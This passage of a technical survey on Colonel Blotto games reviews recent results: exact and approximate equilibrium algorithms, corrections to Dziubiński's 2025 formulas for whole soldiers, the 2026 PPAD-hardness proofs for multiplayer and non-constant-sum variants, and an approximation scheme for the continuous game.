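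"From Battlefields to Elections" gives a polynomial-time algorithm that only approximates the best guarantee. Suppose some strategy can guarantee a payoff of at least u with probability p. For whole soldiers and battlefields of equal value, the algorithm finds a strategy that guarantees at least u/8 with probability p/2. For unequal values, the guaranteed payoff also shrinks with the logarithm of the number of battlefields, and the probability is p/4. This is of little use to a presidential candidate who needs 270 electoral votes, because an eighth of that is about 34, far too few to win.

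Stronger results are known when the player must win at least u with certainty (p = 1). Randomising does not help in this case, so the player needs a single allocation that wins at least u against every reply. In the continuous game, the ellipsoid method finds the best such allocation exactly. For whole soldiers, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one that guarantees at least half the best possible value.

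*Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019) restricts the player to a small, fixed number of allocations, since a campaign can't prepare thousands of plans. The best probabilities for these allocations can be unequal. In one example, a player with four soldiers faces an opponent with six on battlefields worth 5, 5, 5 and 10. The player loses all ties and wants to win battlefields worth at least 10 in total. Choosing among four allocations with equal probability succeeds at most a quarter of the time against the best reply. The player can raise this to 2/5 by choosing (0, 0, 0, 4) with probability 2/5, and (1, 1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0) with probability 1/5 each. An opponent who stops (0, 0, 0, 4) by sending four soldiers to the last battlefield has only two left, which can stop at most one of the other three allocations. Stopping all three takes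 at least three soldiers, which leaves too few to stop (0, 0, 0, 4).

"Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games: Beyond Convexity" (2019) limits the number of allocations a strategy can randomise over. For any fixed limit, it gives polynomial-time schemes that come as close as desired to the best strategy within that limit. It also shows that finding an optimal strategy is exponential-time-complete if the payoff can be any function of the two allocations, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for that general game. This does not show that the majority game is hard, because a majority rule is a much simpler payoff. The approximation schemes do not solve the majority game either, because the best strategy may need many more allocations than the limit allows. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can maximise the chance of a majority with whole soldiers and no such limit appears to be open.

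## 2025: formulas for unequal armies of whole soldiers

Hart's formulas cover unequal armies only if they are nearly the same size, and an algorithm solves one pair of armies at a time. In 2024 Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski wrote that a general description of the equilibria with whole soldiers had "remained elusive". In November 2025 Dziubiński published formulas for a large range of unequal armies on equal battlefields. Solving small games by hand shows that a few of these formulas are wrong as printed.

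### Two battlefields

Liang and colleagues had solved the case of two equal battlefields in 2023. Let D = A − B be the stronger player's surplus, k be A/D rounded down, and r be the remainder. The margin is 1/k in the continuous game, as Gross and Wagner found. It is usually the same with whole soldiers.

The stronger player wants k equally likely bids on the first battlefield, spaced D apart. The lowest must be greater than r and less than D, or the weaker player can do better by sending everything to one battlefield. With 11 soldiers against 6, D is 5 and r is 1, so the lowest bid can be 2, 3 or 4. The stronger player can choose (3, 8) or (8, 3) with equal probability, and the weaker player can do the same with (0, 6) and (6, 0). The margin is then 1/2.

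With 8 soldiers against 5, D is 3 and r is 2, and no whole number lies strictly between 2 and 3. A player with a divisible budget could bid 2.5 or 5.5 and get a margin of 1/2, but with whole soldiers the margin is 5/12. Whenever r = D − 1 and D is at least 2, the margin is halfway between 1/k and 1/(k + 1). If D is 1, the margin is 1/A for even A and 1/(A + 1) for odd A.

Liang and colleagues also study games in which only one player can divide soldiers. With 8 soldiers against 5, the stronger player's margin rises from 5/12 to 1/2 if the stronger player can divide them, and falls to 2/5 if the weaker player can. Being able to divide soldiers therefore gains the stronger player 1/12 but the weaker player only 1/60.

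They also describe all the equilibria. With 11 against 6, the stronger player bids between 2 and 4 on the first battlefield half the time and between 7 and 9 otherwise. The weaker player bids 0 or 1 there half the time and 5 or 6 otherwise. The probabilities within these groups must also satisfy inequalities like those in Macdonell and Mastronardi's continuous solution. When r = D − 1 and D is at least 2, there is only one equilibrium.

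### More strategies for the Lotto game

For three or more battlefields, Dziubiński started from the discrete General Lotto game. In 2012 he completed Hart's work on that game by finding all its optimal strategies for unequal averages. Dziubiński and Jahn's work on all-pay auctions relies on this full list.

Write m for A/n rounded down and R for the remainder. Besides Hart's even and odd distributions, the 2012 list contains distributions that use odd numbers up to some point and even numbers after it. For m = 2 there are two of these:

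- 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5
- 1, 3 and 4, with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5.

The new distributions help when a player cannot use only odd bids. With 12 soldiers on five battlefields, for example, five odd bids cannot add up to 12. By mixing in the new distributions, the player can use some even bids and still play optimally.

### When the stronger army does not divide evenly

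Suppose 12 soldiers face 8 on five equal battlefields, so that m and R are both 2. The continuous margin is (A − B)/A, or about 0.333. With whole soldiers it is 23/75, or about 0.307.

The weaker player can hold the margin to this level by playing (0, 0, 0, 4, 4) with probability 1/3 and (0, 0, 2, 2, 4) with probability 2/3, assigning the numbers to battlefields in random order. Each soldier the stronger player adds to a battlefield after the first then gains at most 4/15. Placing x soldiers on a battlefield earns the stronger player at most 1/5 + (4/15) × (x − 2) there, which averages 23/75 per battlefield when the average x is 2.4.

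The stronger player can mix the two new distributions and the odd distribution equally. One way is to choose (1, 1, 2, 4, 4) with probability 1/3, (1, 1, 3, 3, 4) with probability 1/2 and (1, 2, 2, 3, 4) with probability 1/6, again in random order. The table shows what the weaker player earns from bids against this strategy.

| Weaker player's bid | Expected margin for the weaker player | −1 plus 13/30 per soldier |
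|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30/30 | −30/30 |
| 1 | −19/30 | −17/30 |
| 2 | −4/30 | −4/30 |
| 3 | 7/30 | 9/30 |
| 4 | 22/30 | 22/30 |

No bid earns more than the value in the last column. With eight soldiers, the weaker player's average margin is therefore at most −1 + (8/5) × (13/30) = −23/75.

For any A that is not a multiple of n, and any even B from 2m to nm, Dziubiński's formula for the margin is

(A − B)/A − (B/A) × R(n − R) / [(A − R)(A + n − R)].

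The second term is the stronger player's loss from being unable to divide the army evenly. It arises because the margin is a weighted average of two simpler margins. Against an opponent who averages 1.6 soldiers per battlefield, a player who averaged exactly 2 would have a Lotto margin of 0.2, and one who averaged 3 would have 0.467. The player with 12 soldiers averages 2.4, and gets 60% of the first margin plus 40% of the second. In the continuous game, the margin rises along a curve that flattens as A grows. With whole soldiers, it follows straight lines between multiples of n, which lie below the curve. Against 8 soldiers on five battlefields, each soldier added as the stronger army grows from 11 to 14 raises the margin by the same 0.053.

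The loss disappears at 15 soldiers, where the margin is 7/15, as in the continuous game. There is also no loss whenever n divides A, n and A are both even or both odd, and B is at least 2m − 2. The stronger player can then use Hart's odd distribution, and the parity of B makes no difference.

### When the weaker army is odd

If n does not divide A and B is smaller than nm, the weaker player's only optimal Lotto strategy uses only even bids. The weaker player cannot carry it out in Blotto when B is odd, because even bids always add up to an even number.

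Dziubiński therefore changed the Lotto game so that the weaker player must bid an odd number with probability at least 1/n. Every Blotto strategy for an odd army meets this requirement, since n bids that sum to an odd number include at least one odd bid. As with the ordinary Lotto game, an equilibrium of the changed game gives an equilibrium of Blotto if both players can implement it there.

In the table above, an odd bid earns 2/30 less than the value in the last column. With nine soldiers, the weaker player has to make at least one odd bid, which lowers their average payoff across the five battlefields by at least 2/150. The stronger player's margin is therefore at least 0.220 + 2/150 = 7/30, or about 0.233, compared with 0.250 in the continuous game.

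The weaker player can hold the margin to 7/30 with these three allocations in random order:

| Probability | Allocation |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 |
| 1/2 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 |

Each contains exactly one odd number. Against this strategy, the stronger player earns at most 1/10 + (x − 2)/3 from a bid of x. For an average bid of 2.4, the bound is 7/30.

In general, for odd B between 2m and nm, the stronger player's margin is the formula for even B plus

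min(R, n − R) / [(A − R)(A + n − R)],

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Dziubiński's theorem prints the larger of R and n − R, which would give a margin of 0.240 for 12 soldiers against 9. But the strategies in his own proof lead to the smaller one, and the three allocations above rule out 0.240.

The misprint also affects his conclusion that the stronger player can do better than in the continuous game when the weaker army has an odd number of soldiers. For 12 soldiers against 5, the printed formula gives a margin of 0.587, compared with 0.583 in the continuous game. But the weaker player can hold the margin to 0.580 by choosing between (0, 0, 0, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 3) with equal probability and placing the numbers in random order. If the formula uses the smaller number, the stronger player's gain from facing an odd number of soldiers never exceeds the loss from an army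 that does not divide evenly.

### Very small weaker armies

If B is less than m, the stronger player wins everywhere by sending at least m soldiers to each battlefield. If B equals m, the weaker player can at least hope for a tie by putting the whole army on one battlefield. The stronger player can send m + 1 soldiers to R battlefields chosen at random and m to the others. The weaker player then ties on one battlefield with probability (n − R)/n, so the margin is

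1 − (n − R)/n².

Dziubiński derives this expression but then simplifies it incorrectly to R/n². For two soldiers against one on two battlefields, R/n² is zero, but the stronger player can guarantee a margin of 1/2 by sending one soldier to each battlefield, winning one and tying the other.

The unsimplified expression is not always right either. For nine soldiers against three on three battlefields, it gives 2/3, but the actual margin is 3/4. The stronger player can guarantee 3/4 by choosing (4, 4, 1) with probability 3/4 and (3, 3, 3) with probability 1/4. The weaker player can prevent a larger margin by choosing (3, 0, 0) with probability 3/4 and (2, 1, 0) with probability 1/4. Both players assign the numbers in each triple to battlefields at random. If the weaker player always chose (3, 0, 0), the stronger player could get 7/9 by always choosing (4, 4, 1).

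Dziubiński's proof omits the option of nearly giving up one battlefield to send m + 1 soldiers to several others. That option helps the stronger player only if m and n − R are both at least 3. In all other cases, the expression 1 − (n − R)/n² is correct.

### Games without a formula

The results for 12 soldiers on five battlefields show how much of the range the formulas cover.

| Weaker army B | Margin with whole soldiers | Continuous margin | Formula |
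|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B below m |
| 2 | 0.880 | 1 | B equal to m |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.840 | none |
| 4 | 0.653 | 0.680 | even B |
| 5 | 0.580 | 0.583 | odd B |
| 6 | 0.480 | 0.500 | even B |
| 7 | 0.407 | 0.417 | odd B |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.333 | even B |
| 9 | 0.233 | 0.250 | odd B |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.167 | even B |
| 11 | 0.067 | 0.083 | Hart's, for nearly equal armies |

The weaker player gains more from a soldier that brings their army to an even number. The eighth soldier lowers the opponent's margin by 0.100, and the ninth by 0.073.

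The formulas don't cover a weaker army of three. When n does not divide A, the Lotto solution requires the weaker player to bid 2m, here 4, on some draws, and three soldiers are too few. The same gap in the formulas affects every weaker army with more than m but fewer than 2m soldiers, or fewer than 2m − 2 if n divides A. It corresponds roughly to the continuous games with b between 1/n and 2/n, where the hard budget also rules out the Lotto marginals. If the stronger army has 1,002 soldiers and there are ten battlefields, the formulas miss every weaker army from 101 to 199.

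Ignoring this limit leads to wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that one of Hart's upper bounds fails when B equals m. With five soldiers against two on two battlefields, the bound would cap the stronger player's expected margin at 7/12, but that player can guarantee 3/4 by tossing a coin to choose between (2, 3) and (3, 2).

Some games in the gap are still easy to solve. With 12 soldiers against 3 on five battlefields, the stronger player can place 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4 soldiers in random order. The margin is then 0.76 whether the weaker player keeps the three soldiers together, splits them two and one, or sends each to a different battlefield. The weaker player can prevent a larger margin by choosing (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) with probability 3/4 and (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) with probability 1/4, also in random order. A linear program can solve larger examples. Liang and colleagues' formulas cover the whole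 gap for two battlefields, but there is no general formula for three or more.

In the second group of unsolved games, the number of battlefields, n, is odd, and the size of the stronger army is even and divisible by n. An example is six soldiers on three battlefields. Dziubiński's summary of his results seems to include these games, but his theorems do not cover them. The stronger player's only optimal Lotto strategy is the odd distribution, and three odd numbers cannot add up to six.

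Two examples show that the continuous margin does not simply carry over to this group:

- With six soldiers against four, the margin is 1/3, the same as in the continuous game. The stronger player can use (2, 2, 2), and the weaker player can use (3, 1, 0) in random order.
- With six against five, the margin is 4/27, or 0.148, compared with 0.167 in the continuous game. The stronger player chooses (3, 2, 1) with probability 2/3 and (3, 3, 0) with probability 1/3. The weaker player chooses (3, 2, 0) with probability 2/3 and (4, 1, 0) with probability 1/3. Both shuffle their numbers.

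Dziubiński also leaves out six individual games on three battlefields: 7 soldiers against 5, 13 against 9 or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17. In these games the stronger player cannot implement the strategy his proof uses, but the margin can still match the formula. With 7 against 5, for example, the stronger player can choose with equal probability between (3, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1), and the weaker player between (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). Both assign the numbers to battlefields in random order. This gives a margin of 5/18, the value given by the corrected formula for odd B.

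The games with B = m are open when m and n − R are both at least 3, because the proof fails there. All these results assume that the battlefields have equal value.

### Why formulas are useful when algorithms exist

Dziubiński argues that a formula shows how the outcome depends on the sizes of the armies, including what an extra soldier is worth. Someone with only an algorithm would have to solve many games to notice that the stronger player benefits when their army divides evenly among the battlefields, or that the weaker player benefits from having an even number of soldiers. The explicit strategies also show which bids a player uses and how often.

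Dziubiński's constructions also need at most m(m + 1) equally likely allocations, counting repeats but not random reorderings across battlefields. This limit is six for 12 soldiers on five battlefields and 10,100 for 1,002 soldiers on ten. A player can write down the list without first solving a linear program.

His other argument is weaker. He says numerical methods find only ε-equilibria, which may be far from any exact equilibrium. This is true of Beaglehole and colleagues' learning method, but Behnezhad and colleagues' linear program finds exact equilibria. Distance from an exact equilibrium also matters mainly for predicting how often players will make particular bids, not for securing the value to within ε.

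## September and October 2026: where equilibrium computation becomes hard

The polynomial-time algorithms for whole soldiers need two players whose shares add up to a constant. But in many contests, several parties compete for the same districts, or a market is worth more to one firm than to another. Two papers from autumn 2026 show that there is probably no efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in some games of these kinds. In September, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) studied games with many players in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, by Vasilis Pollatos and Andreas Kontogiannis, followed in October. Both papers deal with whole soldiers, and none of their hardness results applies to the classical game with two players and common values.

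### What PPAD-hardness means

NP-hardness, the usual sign of a difficult problem, suits questions whose answer may be no, such as whether a route shorter than 100 km exists. It fits equilibria poorly because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one, so the difficulty lies in finding it.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for search problems of this kind. In its defining problem, a vast number of points are joined into one-way paths, and a short program computes the points before and after any given point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because a path through finitely many points cannot go on forever without repeating. But the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. PPAD contains the problems that translate into this one.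 A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would also solve all such games in polynomial time. PPAD-completeness is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not prove that no fast algorithm exists.

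Hardness also depends on the accuracy required. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) recounts how researchers first proved general games hard for exponentially small errors, and then for errors that shrink as an inverse power of the game's size. The later result rules out an FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, but it does not cover a fixed error such as 1%. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2018 that even a constant error is hard to reach for some games with many players, but only for some very small constant.

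### Why constant-sum games with two players escape

In a constant-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts the player most, so a linear program can find one player's equilibrium strategy without working out the other's. If the payoffs do not add up to a constant, the opponent's best reply may not be the most damaging, so the two strategies have to be found together, each a best reply to the other. Knowing which allocations each player uses would reduce the problem to linear equations and inequalities, but there are exponentially many combinations to try.

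A constant sum is not enough to make equilibria easy to compute when there are three players. Any two-player game can be made constant-sum by adding a third player who makes no choices and receives whatever payoff keeps the total fixed.

With three players, exact equilibria can also involve irrational probabilities. Bichler and Ghosh give an example with three battlefields, where one player has three soldiers, the other two have one each, and all the battlefield values are whole numbers. In one equilibrium, the player with three soldiers chooses (0, 1, 2) with probability (√8689 − 73)/70, or about 0.289, and (0, 2, 1) otherwise. This equilibrium has no rational equilibrium near it, although the game has one elsewhere. It is still unknown whether some game of this kind has only irrational equilibria.

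### Many players with three soldiers each

Bichler and Ghosh's main model has player-specific values and splits ties equally. They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every player has exactly three soldiers.

A player with three soldiers and 100 battlefields has only 171,700 allocations, few enough for a computer to list, so the number of allocations is not the obstacle here. The players also interact in a very limited way. On each battlefield a player can only win, tie or lose, and it makes no difference which opponent sent the soldiers.

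The proof encodes Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem from Deligkas and colleagues, in such games. An instance of Pure-Circuit is a circuit of logic gates that may contain loops, and the task is to give every wire a value consistent with its gates. Three NOT gates in a ring have no consistent assignment of zeros and ones, so wires may also carry values between 0 and 1, which count as garbage. A NOT gate whose input is garbage may output any value.

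If that were the only rule, assigning garbage to every wire would solve every circuit. The PURIFY gate prevents this. It copies an input of 0 or 1 to its two outputs, and if the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The AND gate must output 0 whenever either input is 0, even if the other is garbage. Deligkas and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy if any of these requirements is weakened.

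### How battlefields imitate gates

Bichler and Ghosh represent each wire by a player with three soldiers and two battlefields, the wire's 0-battlefield and its 1-battlefield, each worth 1 to that player. The other players who value these battlefields have only one soldier each, so two soldiers on a battlefield are certain to win it. In equilibrium, the wire's player keeps one soldier on each battlefield and adds the third to one of them. The wire carries 0 if the third soldier goes to the 0-battlefield at least 98% of the time, 1 if it goes to the 1-battlefield at least that often, and garbage otherwise.

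Suppose a NOT gate has input u and output v, and u carries 0. The gate then works through a chain of other players:

1. A detector with one soldier values u's 0-battlefield at 1 and a side battlefield at 1/20. Because u's player nearly always has two soldiers on the 0-battlefield, the detector moves to the side battlefield.
2. A blocker with two soldiers values this side battlefield at 1 and another one at 1.1. The detector now contests the first, so the blocker nearly always sends both soldiers to the second and wins 1.1. If the blocker often sent one to each, a guard with one soldier would contest the second as well, and the blocker would earn at most 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05.
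3. Two pressure players with one soldier each would otherwise stay on the second side battlefield. They cannot beat two soldiers there, so they turn to v's 1-battlefield.
4. If v's player has only one soldier on the 1-battlefield, the pressure players reduce that player's share of it to 1/3. Putting the third soldier on the 0-battlefield then earns at most 4/3, while putting it on the 1-battlefield earns at least 3/2. The player chooses the 1-battlefield, so v carries 1.

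A mirror image of this chain handles the case where u carries 1. The AND gate uses three pressure players for each 0 input but only one for each 1 input, so a single 0 outweighs a 1.

The PURIFY gate has a detector on each of the input's two battlefields. Its first output is 0 if the detector on the 0-battlefield leaves and 1 if it stays. Its second output is 1 if the detector on the 1-battlefield leaves and 0 if it stays. A detector is certain to stay if the probability that the input's player has two soldiers on that detector's battlefield is at most 55%. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or less, and the detector on that battlefield stays. At least one output is therefore a definite 0 or 1, even if the input is garbage.

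Finally, every player has four private battlefields of small value. These give players a better use for a soldier than sending it to a battlefield worth nothing to them, where it might disturb another gate.

### The role of c/N

This argument requires a well-supported equilibrium, a strict kind of approximate equilibrium in which every allocation a player ever uses earns within ε of the best reply. Computing one is hard at a constant ε.

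In an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may occasionally use a much worse allocation, as long as the average loss is at most ε. If each of N players sends a soldier to the wrong battlefield with probability ε, the strays can add up to about Nε soldiers on one battlefield. That could overwhelm the incentives that make a gate work. Bichler and Ghosh therefore prove hardness for ordinary equilibria only at an accuracy of c/N, where c is a small constant. (They write c/n, with n for the number of players.)

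If players may send soldiers only to battlefields they value, only a bounded number of players can affect any one battlefield, and the problem is hard at a constant ε for ordinary equilibria too. Without this restriction, it is not known whether ordinary equilibria are hard to find at a constant ε. The constants in the proof make c smaller than 10^−12, so equilibria accurate enough for most practical purposes might still be easy to find.

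### One soldier, two soldiers and unequal ties

When each player has one soldier, each picks a single battlefield, and the payoff depends on how much the player values that battlefield and how many others pick it. This is a congestion game, a type of game that always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

The case where each player has two soldiers is open. In the proof for three, the wire's player needs two soldiers on one battlefield to drive the detector away. The third soldier, on the other battlefield, earns a share that shrinks when pressure players arrive, and this makes the wire's player respond to them. The proof does not work for two soldiers because the player would have none left for the other battlefield.

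In practice, ties may not be split equally, since an incumbent may have an advantage in a close contest. Bichler and Ghosh allow any tie rule under which a tied player's share never rises when more players join the tie. Some of these rules make the problem PPAD-hard even if every player has one soldier and all battlefields have the same value for everyone. This result holds for ordinary equilibria at a constant ε. The hardness comes from the tie rule, whereas the other proof uses three soldiers and player-specific values.

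When tied players split a battlefield equally, the problem also belongs to PPAD, and is therefore PPAD-complete, if input size is measured by the number of soldiers rather than the number of digits needed to write that number. The proof represents each mixed strategy as a flow through the layered graph from the 2016 algorithm. A player's expected share of a battlefield is computed by considering the opponents one by one and updating the probability that exactly t of them have matched the player's bid and none has exceeded it, in which case the player receives 1/(t + 1) of the battlefield. Under unequal tie rules, the share may depend on which opponents tie, and even computing its expected value can be hard.

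### Two players and two battlefields

Pollatos and Kontogiannis show that finding an equilibrium can be hard even with two players and two battlefields if the payoffs have a different shape. They developed early versions of their proofs with ChatGPT. In their games, a player's payoff on each battlefield never falls when that player sends more soldiers and never rises when the opponent does. Against any fixed number of opposing soldiers, it takes at most four values. The two players' payoffs do not add up to a constant. Finding an ε-equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard when ε shrinks as a fixed inverse power of the game's size.

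The proof starts from a class of two-player games whose equilibria were already known to be hard to find. Every payoff in these games is 0 or 1, and each row and column of either player's payoff table contains at most three ones. With two battlefields, a player's bid on the first determines the whole allocation, so each bid can stand for one row or column of the table.

The difficulty is that the payoffs in such a table can go up and down. Suppose that, against some choice by the opponent, a player should earn 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 as the bid on the first battlefield rises from 0 to 5. Pollatos and Kontogiannis split this sequence into a rising and a falling part:

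| Bid on the first battlefield | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff from the second | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every soldier added to the first battlefield comes from the second, so the second battlefield's payoff rises with the number of soldiers sent there, as the rules require. Each battlefield's payoff also drops by 3 for every soldier the opponent sends there, which makes it fall as the opponent sends more. Since the opponent's army is fixed, the total subtracted is the same however the opponent divides it. Adding a constant makes the payoffs nonnegative.

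With more battlefields, the payoffs can be even simpler. A player who sends fewer soldiers to a battlefield than some threshold earns nothing there. A player who reaches the threshold earns a fixed amount, plus a bonus if the opponent falls short of it. The proof arranges the battlefields in a grid. One player does best by reaching all the thresholds in a row, and the other by reaching all those in a column. The row and column share one battlefield, where both players miss the bonus, and the size of the missed bonus encodes the payoff for that row and column.

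The thresholds must prevent a player from doing as well with any other set of battlefields. They record the number of battlefields in the set, the sum of their row numbers and the sum of the squares of those numbers. If d row numbers add up to d × i and their squares add up to d × i², the row numbers have zero variance, so they all equal i.

### Games of fixed rank

Some two-player games remain tractable even though their payoffs do not add up to a constant. A game's rank measures how complicated the sum of the two players' payoffs is. In a game of rank r, this sum is a function of one player's allocation, plus a function of the other's, plus r products that each multiply a function of one allocation by a function of the other. Classical Blotto has rank 0. If both players also received a bonus proportional to the product of their bids on one battlefield, the rank would be 1.

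For any fixed r, Pollatos and Kontogiannis's algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of battlefields and soldiers and in 1/ε, though the degree of the polynomial may grow with r. The algorithm minimises the total that the two players could gain by changing strategy, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The r products are the only nonlinear part of this problem, and a known method for quadratic optimisation handles them.

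This does not solve the game with player-specific values. In that game, the sum of payoffs depends on who wins the battlefields that the players value differently, and the rank generally grows with the size of the armies.

### How the tie rule changes the answer

Pollatos and Kontogiannis also return to the rule that the highest bid wins, allowing any number of players, each of whom may value the battlefields differently. If every player who ties for the highest bid receives the full value of the battlefield, their algorithm computes an exact equilibrium without randomising, in time polynomial in the number of digits of the army sizes.

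Suppose three players have 6, 4 and 2 soldiers to place on four battlefields, and nobody receives the value of an empty battlefield. The player with six places (3, 1, 1, 1), and the others can win a battlefield by matching the number of soldiers there. The player with four can win the first battlefield and one other, or all of the last three. The player with two wins their two favourites among the last three. Nobody can do better by moving soldiers, because matching takes nothing away from the player with six, who still receives the full value of all four battlefields.

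Under equal splitting, matching a bid does reduce the other player's payoff, and this construction no longer works. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove that finding an equilibrium under this rule is PPAD-hard with only five players. In their proof, two of the players use special allocations to represent the rows and columns of a general two-player game. When both use these allocations, they tie on exactly one battlefield, and splitting its value gives them the payoffs for that row and column.

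The other three players keep the two main players to the special allocations. Two of the three, the stabilisers, spread their bids so evenly that half the intended number of soldiers beats both of them only about a quarter of the time, which makes incomplete versions of the allocations a poor use of soldiers. The third, the inspector, controls how often the main players use the special allocations.

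The five-player result is for errors that shrink as a fixed power of the game's size. The proof uses errors of P^−800, where P is at least 100 and grows with the game it encodes. Because these errors are so small, the result gives no reason to think that rough approximations are hard to find with five players.

### Which changes cause hardness

The table covers the discrete game. Except where it says otherwise, the highest bid wins and ties are split equally.

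| Players | Values | Other conditions | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | common | none | exact, in polynomial time |
| 2 | player-specific | none | open |
| 2 | set by the payoff rule | monotone step payoffs, not constant-sum | PPAD-hard, even with two battlefields |
| 2 | set by the payoff rule | fixed rank | approximate, in polynomial time |
| 3 or 4 | player-specific | none | open |
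| 5 | player-specific | none | PPAD-hard |
| many | player-specific | one soldier each | exact, in polynomial time |
| many | player-specific | two soldiers each | open |
| many | player-specific | three soldiers each | PPAD-hard |
| many | common | more than one soldier each | open |
| many | common | unequal tie shares, one soldier each | PPAD-hard |
| any number | player-specific | full value to every top bidder | exact, in polynomial time |

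Changing the payoff shape alone can make equilibria hard to compute, even with just two players. Unequal tie shares can also make them hard to compute when there are many players, even if all players assign the same values to the battlefields. With equal splitting, the existing hardness proofs need both several players and values that differ between players, and nobody has shown that either condition is enough alone.

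Bichler and Ghosh list these two cases as open, along with two soldiers each and a constant number of players. The five-player theorem resolves the case of a constant number of players. Pollatos and Kontogiannis name two players with player-specific values as the next question. The known formulas for continuous versions of that game do not show how hard the discrete version is. Neither paper settles the three- and four-player cases.

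The classical game stays in the first row. In a November paper on its continuous version, Bichler and Ghosh describe their hardness result as pointing in a different direction, because it needs more players and values that differ from player to player.

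## November 2026: approximate equilibria for all budgets and values

By 2026 the continuous two-player game with common values had exact solutions when there were two battlefields, when all battlefields had equal value, or when the players had equal budgets. A numerical method covered games where no battlefield is worth more than b/2. For the remaining games, no efficient method could find an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε. *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games* (2020) noted that the polynomial-time algorithms all allocated soldiers in whole numbers. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022) left open the "heavily skewed" games, where budgets or values are very unequal.

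Three battlefields worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 show the gap. With equal budgets, both players send everything to the first. With b = 0.38, the game can still be solved by hand. The stronger player can outbid 0.38 on only two battlefields and has about 0.24 left for the third. The stronger player places this smaller bid on the first battlefield with probability 1/5 and on each of the others with probability 2/5. The weaker player sends everything to one battlefield, chosen with the same probabilities, and wins 0.1 on average. Once b is above 0.4, the weaker player can bid more than that smaller amount on two battlefields at once, so this solution no longer works.

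In November 2026 Bichler and Ghosh gave a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) for computing equilibria with all budgets and battlefield values. Unlike the rescaling method of Vu and colleagues, it reaches any accuracy ε even when there are few battlefields.

### Why a fine grid is not enough

The obvious approach is to allow only bids that are multiples of some small step and solve the resulting discrete game, in which each bid is a whole number of soldiers. With steps of 1/300, budgets of 1 and 2/3 become armies of 300 and 200, which the layered-graph linear program can handle. Perchet and colleagues suggested approximating the continuous game this way. If a small enough step always gave an ε-Nash equilibrium, and the number of steps grew only polynomially with n and 1/ε, this method would already be an FPTAS.

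Bichler and Ghosh show that it can fail with just two equal battlefields and budgets of 1 and 2/3, where the weaker player's true share is 1/3. On the grid of 300 steps, the weaker player sends 0, 100 or 200 to the first battlefield with equal probability and the rest to the second. The stronger player uses the four allocations in this table, which also gives the weaker player's share from two replies.

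| Stronger player's bids | Probability | Reply of 100 and 100 | Reply of 99.5 and 100.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 201 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 and 199 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 and 100 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 201 and 99 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average share | | 1/3 | 5/12 |

No reply in whole steps earns the weaker player more than 1/3, and the stronger player cannot get more than 2/3, so the two strategies are an exact equilibrium on the grid. But the reply of 99.5 and 100.5 earns the weaker player 5/12, a gain of 1/12 of the total value. Beating both 99 on the first battlefield and 100 on the second takes 100 + 101 = 201 in whole steps, one more than the budget, but only 99.5 + 100.5 = 200 in half steps.

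On a finer grid, with 600 and 400 steps, the stronger player can send 199, 201, 400 or 401 to the first battlefield with the same four probabilities, and the weaker player again gains 1/12 by leaving the grid. The same is true however small the steps are.

Some equilibrium strategies on the grid are also optimal in the continuous game. For example, the stronger player could choose 70, 150 or 230 on the first battlefield with equal probability. But a linear program may return either this strategy or one that is not optimal in the continuous game. Perchet and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because it starts from known marginals that spread the positive bids evenly over an interval, so a tiny increase in a positive bid gains very little.

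### A value for the continuous game

Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm computes each player's strategy separately, looking for one that keeps the payoff of the opponent's best reply as low as possible. The two strategies form an approximate equilibrium only if the shares that the players can guarantee themselves add up to 1, and von Neumann's theorem does not ensure this here.

Perchet and colleagues had relied on a general theorem that Philip Reny published in 1999, and *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) cited a 1986 theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Bichler and Ghosh found that the conditions of both theorems can fail in Colonel Blotto.

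The paper's example has two equal battlefields and budgets of 1 and 1/3. Suppose the stronger player bids 1/3 and 2/3, and the weaker player bids 1/3 and 0. They tie on the first battlefield, so their shares are 3/4 and 1/4. If the stronger player moves even a tiny amount from the second battlefield to the first, the shares jump to 1 and 0.

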